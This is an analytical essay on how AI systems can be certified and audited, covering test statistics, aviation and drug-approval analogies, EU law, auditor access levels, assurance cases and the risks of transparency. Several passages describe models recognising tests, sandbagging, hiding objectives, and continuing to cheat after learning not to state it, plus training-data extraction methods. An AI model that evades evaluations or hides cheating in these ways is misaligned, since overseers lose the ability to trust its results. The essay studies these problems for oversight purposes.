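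Testing alone can't show that software is reliable enough for an aircraft. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a possible shortcut, writing three programs separately and letting them vote. If each fails once in 1,000 trials, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million. But the programs might fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they rarely do takes about as much testing as before. A developer who uses one AI model to check another faces the same difficulty.

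Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing, if the assessor knows nothing else about it. To claim more, the assessor needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works or how its developers built it.

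Language models are easier to test in one respect, because developers can run many copies at once. Anthropic's last scan for serious incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If that many independent trials contained no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about six per billion. A scan that caught only half of all failures would double the bound. Developers can therefore run enough trials to support quite strong claims, provided the trials are independent, the scan is reliable and the tests resemble real use.

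### Tests that differ from real use

Those conditions are hard to meet. Suppose 1% of the prompts in real use are of a kind that the tests left out. Then 3,000 clean trials say nothing about that 1%, and the upper bound on the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

Nearly all of this comes from the missing 1% of prompts, and more tests of the usual kind would not reduce it. People also keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, and attackers look for the prompts that testers missed. An attacker who has found the right prompt can trigger a failure every time, even if it would occur only once in a billion ordinary prompts.

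Repeating well-known test questions doesn't help much, because the model may have seen them in training. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. Also, if the model has been updated since the trials, they tested a different system.

The evidence is even weaker if the model recognises some of the tests. If it recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 300 are informative, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. A tester who doesn't know the percentage can't make this correction. The recognised tests may also be the ones about blackmail or sabotage, where the result matters most.

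*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, because the auditor queries the system itself instead of a description of it. Such tests are therefore better evidence than a developer's paperwork. But an accurate record of how a model answered one prompt does not guarantee how it will answer another.

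### Medicines without a known mechanism

The best-known argument against requiring explanations comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works, but trials showed that both drugs helped. London thinks people should judge medical AI the same way, by carefully measuring its accuracy and reliability in the setting where doctors will use it.

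A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial found that two of them more than doubled the death rate compared with a placebo. An auditor who understood that one pathway correctly but skipped the trial would have approved a harmful treatment.

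London's argument works well for a narrow tool, such as a network that detects tumours in scans. Its developers can draw test cases from the hospitals that will use it and compare its answers with later biopsies. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses to test, unlike a drug trialled for headaches.

Unlike a drug, an AI model may detect that it is being tested, and its developer could change it every few months under the same approval. A flaw in a popular model can also affect millions of conversations on the same day, whereas a drug's side effects usually harm patients one at a time. Drug approval is the standard example of approval without a known mechanism, but even it includes some evidence about the product itself, because regulators inspect a drug's composition and how the company makes it as well as the trial results.

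### Aircraft software

Authorities can't test aircraft software for billions of hours, so they look at how engineers built it. Under the standard DO-178C, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. For example, an assessor can find the lines that implement a requirement to warn the crew when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up. Engineers must justify or remove code that serves no requirement.

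The most critical software must also pass tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. The warning needs only three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. It should sound only in the first. For ten conditions, engineers often need only 11 tests instead of all 1,024 combinations, because they can read the code and see how the conditions combine.

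Tracing code to requirements and checking that tests run all of it is not enough to certify a neural network. The program that runs a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a single prompt can exercise nearly every line of code. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no weight traces back to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed *learning assurance* in its *Guidance for Level 1 and 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist a human or work with one. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, document the training, and provide evidence that the network copes with new data and small disturbances. EASA also asks for explainability, both for the engineers and investigators who examine a system and for the crew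 who use it, but it doesn't ask anyone to account for every weight.

Formal verification works best when developers can state the operating conditions exactly. The collision-avoidance networks that researchers checked with Reluplex have five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft. A chatbot's input can be any text, and nobody can list everything it should do.

Aviation also shows that complete readability is not enough to make software safe. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software worked as specified, but its designers had let it act on a single sensor, and that sensor was wrong. Engineers could read every line of the code, but closer reading would not have helped unless someone had also questioned the requirements.

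### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act regulates high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and policing, and some safety parts of products. Article 13 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires such a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The developer must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, but must describe its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, and to override or stop it.

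These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, though those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For aviation, the regulation requires only that future rules take the Act's requirements into account.

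The Act's preamble comes closer than its articles to requiring full visibility. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, designers should enable deployers to "understand how the AI system works". If this meant explaining all of a large language model's computation, nobody could do it. But a recital only helps interpret the articles and creates no duty of its own.

*Annex VII*, on the European Commission's website, allows independent assessors full access to the training and test data where relevant. They can examine the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the developer can carry out the assessment itself.

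Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The explanation covers "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision", as quoted in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapters, and the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

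Europeans already had a similar right under the EU's data protection law, and a dispute in Austria clarified it. A phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain personal data equal weight, and its information suggested her credit was good. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores to check them against.

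The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, and an applicant can get that information by rerunning the model. A perfect trace of the whole computation would not have met the court's test on its own.

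The court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain simply by invoking trade secrets. The company must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) discusses a similar idea for bodies that oversee AI, called *qualified transparency*, which allows officials to examine secrets that the public can't.

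Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties, and can show they meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. The code commits them to state-of-the-art test methods that minimise "model deception during model evaluation", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The examples include fine-tuning (training the model further) but not reading the model's activations. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) often ties duties to the state of the art, so this duty might come to include internal evidence as the tools improve. The code also calls for appropriate access for outside evaluators, but does not define what access is appropriate. The Commission has had the power to demand access to models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of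 the Code of Practice* (2025).

None of these rules requires full visibility. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models does not require it either, but it does make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### How much access auditors need

The case for giving auditors access to a model's internals does not depend on full visibility. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several grades of access.

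| Access | What the auditor gets | What this adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks that use those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any operation on the model, but no way to copy the weights | Attacks that use gradients, interpretability tools and fine-tuning |
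| White-box | The weights themselves | The same methods, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or the development process |

An auditor can have outside-the-box access alongside any other kind. Casper and colleagues want every audit to state what access the auditor had, since "we found no problems" means little without it. They also note that black-box auditors can't study a model separately from the filters around it. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. This matters if the developer later sells the model without the filter.

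The success of black-box tools in AuditBench weakens the case for today's interpretability tools, but not the whole case for white-box access, which also allows methods that don't require an explanation of how a model works. With gradients, an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would bring a model closer to a forbidden answer. Fine-tuning can recover a model's hidden abilities, as it did with the sandbagging models.

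Documents are sometimes more useful than weights, as the training data were in the experiment with the hidden objective. For many audits, the most useful combination would be de facto white-box access, which keeps the weights on the developer's computers, together with the training data and records.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers use assurance cases for railways, offshore platforms and nuclear plants. They divide the main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check.

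Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to draft discharge letters, and will accept a dangerous error in at most 1 letter in 10,000. Testing this directly would take 30,000 letters without an error. But a doctor reads every draft before it goes out, so the hospital can divide the claim in two. If 300 sample drafts contain no dangerous errors, the model's error rate is below 1%. If doctors catch all of 300 errors that testers have planted in other drafts, they miss fewer than 1%. Together these give

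1% × 1% = 1 in 10,000

from 600 letters. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%. Nobody has looked inside the model.

A weak step in the argument is the assumption that doctors catch the model's own errors as reliably as the planted ones, and a good assurance case makes this step easy to find. A fluent model may make errors that look unusually plausible, and doctors may read less carefully after months of good drafts. The hospital can respond by planting more realistic errors and repeating the check regularly.

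For more powerful models, *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Tests and ordinary security engineering can provide much of the support for the first two. Evidence from inside the model matters more when the model is too capable for those arguments and the developer has to argue that it is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy model could pass the same tests.

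An assurance case can also become a way to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious fire hazards. An independent reviewer whose job is to attack the argument can partly remedy this problem.

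### Guarantees about actions

Proposals for *guaranteed-safe AI* aim for much stronger evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines such a system by three components. A *world model* describes how actions affect the environment. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

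Suppose an AI system proposes insulin doses. In the world model, one unit lowers a patient's blood sugar by at most 50 points, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay above 70. If the patient's level is 180, two units would leave it at 80 or higher, so the verifier accepts that dose. Three units could lower it to 30, so the verifier rejects that dose. The guarantee holds for every dose the verifier accepts, even if the network proposing the doses is completely opaque.

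This is a counterexample to the premise that only a complete explanation can cover untested situations. The difficulty is now in getting the world model right. After hard exercise, for example, one unit might lower the patient's blood sugar by 70 points, so the approved dose of two units would take it from 180 to a dangerous 40. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cautious world models for this reason. They add that a world model needs to describe only the effects that matter to the specification.

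Even that much is out of reach for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has a reliable model of what a paragraph of advice will lead its readers to do, or a precise definition of harmful advice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes verifiable world models as still challenging to build, and lists other routes, such as turning part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that software can verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their own world models as they act, in a form that a verifier can analyse. This could help in places that nobody has modelled in advance, but the certifier would have to check that the agent had learned the right model.

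### Which claims need internal evidence

Whether a certifier needs to look inside therefore depends on the claim. Some examples:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Does it require looking inside? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gives a wrong dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary questions | At least 3,000 clean trials on questions like those in real use | No |
| Changing only an applicant's recorded sex would not have changed this decision | Running the same model again with that entry changed | No |
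| The system can't pay out more than €1,000 without approval | Inspection of the payment software | No, only the software around the model |
| The benchmark questions were not in the training data | A search of the data | No, but it requires the training data |
| The model is not hiding an ability | Fine-tuning, together with strong attacks | It requires operations on the weights, but not an explanation |
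| The good test results do not depend on recognising the tests | Suppressing the recognition and testing again, as well as more realistic tests | Yes, at least in part |
| No prompt will make the model insert vulnerabilities into code | A proof or an explanation that covers every prompt | Yes, and far more than present tools can show |

The claim about an applicant's sex is narrower than a claim that the lender doesn't discriminate. The model could still treat women worse by relying on something that varies with sex, such as part-time work. To investigate that, an auditor would need data about the applicants as a group, even with a perfect explanation of the network.

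A certifier can ask whether the use depends on the claim about vulnerabilities. The company could instead claim that no code from the model runs until a separate program and a human reviewer have checked it, and test those checks by planting vulnerabilities. The planted ones might be easier to find than those a capable model would write. If the company can't show that its checks are good enough, and the code controls something like a power station, the certifier should refuse the certificate.

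## What are the costs and dangers of making everything visible?

A certifier may need evidence from inside a model, but disclosing that evidence can do harm. How much harm depends on what the developer reveals and to whom. It could reveal the model's weights, explanations of its internal workings, or the reasons for a single decision, and it could reveal them to its own staff, to outside auditors, or to everyone.

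| | Developer's staff | Outside auditors | The public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Gain: they can run and repair the model. Loss: more people could leak it. | Gain: stronger tests. Loss: more places to steal from. | Gain: independent research. Loss: nobody can withdraw the model. |
| Internal explanations | Gain: they can find the cause of a fault. Loss: training on the readings may spoil them as a test. | Gain: a check on the developer's claims. Loss: a false explanation may persuade. | Gain: wider scrutiny. Loss: the knowledge may help others build stronger models. |
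| Reasons for one decision | Gain: they can correct errors. Loss: they see more personal data. | Gain: patterns of unfair treatment. Loss: they see it too. | Gain: people can challenge decisions. Loss: trade secrets, and applicants who game the system. |

"Transparency" can mean any of these nine things, and a good argument for one may not support another. For example, an applicant who has been refused gains nothing from a file of 2.8 trillion numbers.

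### Theft and copies

A model's weights contain the results of everything its developer spent on data, computing and research. RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in a 2024 study that anyone who stole the weights would get direct access to those results. The thief could also run the model without its usual filters and monitoring, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The RAND study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The possible attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. RAND concluded that if AI improved rapidly, developers would need to start investing far more in security immediately. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, including in 2026, so a skilled attack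 may now take fewer people.

Every extra copy adds to the risk. Suppose each organisation that holds the weights has a 1% chance per year of losing them to a thief. If a developer gives copies to nine auditors, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

This is a strong reason to let auditors work on the developer's computers instead of giving them copies of the model. Even then, detailed readings can reveal weights. If part of a layer computes 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, anyone who sees its output for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) learns both weights. Larger layers take more readings, so the developer also has to limit how much data leaves its computers.

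Publishing the weights makes theft pointless, but it can't be undone. If someone discovers next year that Kimi K3 has a dangerous ability, Moonshot AI will not be able to recall the model. But interpretability research depends heavily on published weights. Without them, researchers outside Meta could not have traced circuits through Llama's neurons, and nobody could have checked Goodfire's figures on 23 other models. Publication seems worthwhile for a model that could do little damage, but less so as models become more dangerous.

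### Trade secrets and useful knowledge

An explanation reveals much less than the weights but can still be worth hiding. Suppose a lender's model gives points for having a savings account, because people who have one tend to repay. If the lender publishes this, applicants can open an account with €1 the day before they apply. They get the points without becoming more likely to repay, so the model predicts repayment less accurately. Publishing a factor doesn't cause this problem if people can't fake it, or if it makes them more likely to repay.

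Secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the same information from an auditor bound to confidentiality, or from a court, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

Knowing how models work can also help people build stronger ones. In its early interpretability research, Anthropic found attention heads that look for the last time a word appeared and copy what followed it. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in a text, for example, these heads help the model predict "Sally" the next time it reads "Aunt". In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this copying task to find weaknesses in an alternative to the transformer, then designed a better version.

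Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges the fear that interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves until they become superintelligent. Goodfire replies that it isn't trying to do this and wants to learn from specialised scientific models instead. But other companies with different aims can use whatever it publishes. Goodfire also predicts that its methods will let models learn more from each example, which would help anyone who trains a model, whatever their purpose. Keeping the findings secret, however, would also keep them from safety researchers, who need them to check one another's work.

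### Other people's data

Weights can contain personal information from the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J-6B, an older open model, 5,000 times with an email header with blank "From", "To" and "Subject" lines. Over three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 different email addresses from the messages of the energy company Enron, which were in the training data.

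Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks are only good guesses. A model that sees someone's name and employer can often guess their email address without having memorised it. The researchers gave models with up to 13 billion weights the text that came before an email address in the training data. The largest model recovered 1.08% of the addresses, and on average about 90% of each recovered address was already in the prompt. When less than half of an address was in the prompt, the models almost never recovered it, in any of 32 languages.

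A blank header gives no hint of a particular address, so guessing is a poor explanation for the GPT-J result. Both results could be right if models mainly memorise text that appears many times in training, as the addresses in one company's emails do.

Memorisation of books is just as uneven. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words.

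Cooper and colleagues' method shows why access can protect privacy as well as threaten it. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5% of the time. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. Someone who could see only outputs would need about 1,000 attempts to get a passage at that threshold once, whereas someone with the token probabilities can measure the risk in a single run. An auditor could use this access to find personal data that the developer should remove, but a stranger could use it to collect the data.

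The European Data Protection Board coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) counts a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant by any means people are reasonably likely to use. Regulators may judge a public model differently from one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of people can attack a public model in unknown ways. A developer that publishes its model's weights may therefore find it harder to show that they contain no personal data.

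Explanations of a model's internal states can expose users too, as when Anthropic's autoencoder described one user as a native Russian speaker. A company that stored such explanations for every conversation would accumulate guesses about its users' nationality, health or politics. The model might never have expressed these guesses in its answers, and many would be false.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

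People might accept these drawbacks if seeing more of a model reliably led to better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people, who used a simple formula to help them estimate the prices of flats. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the formula's weights.

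The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same flat with one. Anyone who saw the weights could have worked out this mistake. Yet in three of the four experiments, people who saw the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who didn't.

The extra numbers probably distracted them. The difference disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the formula, or when a message pointed out the flat's unusual combination of rooms. Transparency did have one clear benefit, since people who saw a formula with only two factors were better at predicting its output. The researchers also used the weight on bathrooms to work out which flats the formula would get wrong.

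Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them advice. On beer reviews, the system alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the system's advice and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the system also highlighted the words behind its advice, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant change.

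That average hides two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the advice was right and lower it when the advice was wrong. Suppose they add 2 percentage points in the 84% of cases where the advice is right and cost 10 points in the other 16%:

0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08

Explanations barely change overall accuracy, but they make people worse at catching the system's mistakes, which is usually what those people are there to do. On book reviews, however, explanations helped even when the system's advice was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes on the reviews were so obvious that people learned to rely on it less.

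### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

A language model can write convincing reasons for almost any answer. Three recent studies let us compare how often people accepted right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) asked 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly taken from science articles, and 30% of the details were wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave 125 people answers to difficult science and maths exam questions, and half of the answers were wrong.

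| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted if right | Accepted if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | about 91% | about 26% |
| | Three relevant passages | about 84% | about 19% |
| | Explanation | about 98% | about 60% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
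| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Irons and colleagues report average accuracy and acceptance rates that imply people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article and only 40% with an explanation, though explanations cut the time per answer from 46 seconds to 25. The model was told to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

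In all three studies, people accepted the most wrong answers when they saw an explanation in favor of the answer. They did better with sources or passages they could check the answer against. Showing both sides also looks promising, but each group in the exam study judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of up to about 14 points could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that seeing the model's reasoning makes people accept more answers, right or wrong, because acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed.

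*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who trusted a model's reasoning more noticed fewer of its errors, although they may have trusted it because they missed the errors. None of these experiments tested professional auditors or explanations of a network's internals. But a natural language autoencoder's explanations are also fluent and often contain false details, so auditors would be wise to write down their own view of a transcript before reading the explanations.

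### Training on internal readings

Developers can also use what they see inside a model to change it. Goodfire calls its version of this *intentional design*. A model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang, for example, learns both the maths and the slang. Goodfire uses interpretability tools to split what the model would learn from each example into labelled parts, so a developer could keep the maths and discard the slang.

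Critics object that a measure stops being reliable once a model trains against it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI system cards, called training on interpretability readings "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 essay. Dario Amodei had hoped to use interpretability as an independent test of a finished model, but such a test is much less useful if the model has trained on it.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 have a hidden aim. A tool raises an alarm for 90 of those 100, and for 90 of the other 900. The developer discards every model that sets off the alarm. Of the 820 that remain, 10 have a hidden aim, so the proportion has fallen from 10% to 1.2%. This is an improvement, but the tool can't help find the last ten, because it raised no alarm for any of the 820. Training a flagged model instead of discarding it adds a further risk, because the training may produce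 a model that keeps its aim without setting off the alarm.

OpenAI researchers observed something similar with written reasoning in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it eventually stopped writing this but went on cheating.

Goodfire replies that the outcome depends on the method. To reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, it rewarded a model according to a probe's readings. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so training could not change how that copy represented a text. Goodfire reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is good evidence that training on a probe's readings doesn't always make them unreliable. However, researchers can check a hallucination probe by looking up facts, but they have no comparable way to check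 a probe for hidden aims.

Goodfire also suggests training models with one set of interpretability tools and testing them with another. It concedes that this is still hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks work may miss the same problems. Under this proposal, auditors would have a reason to keep some of their tools secret from developers, because a test is independent only if nobody has trained the model to pass it.

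### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is a double standard to demand more detailed explanations from AI systems than from people. When a person such as a judge explains a decision, we accept reasons expressed as beliefs and goals, without asking how the person's brain produced them. They think explanations of the same kind should generally be enough for an AI system.

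The reasons people give for their choices are often untrue. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned the position.

One reply is that a single model can make decisions for millions of people. Suppose three lenders employ loan officers who each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse 1 good applicant in 1,000. If the lenders all use the same model with the same error rate, they will all refuse the same 1 in 10. The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have also defended a higher standard of transparency for some automated decisions, including those in transport.

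Another reply is that a machine is often easier to inspect than a person. A lender can rerun a model with one entry changed, but a loan officer given the changed application would remember the first one. This justifies asking more of machines where the extra evidence is easy to get, but not demanding a complete explanation of a model like K3, which nobody can provide.

Holding machines to the human standard also has a drawback, because it would mean accepting plausible reasons that may be false. A language model can produce such reasons in seconds for every decision it makes.
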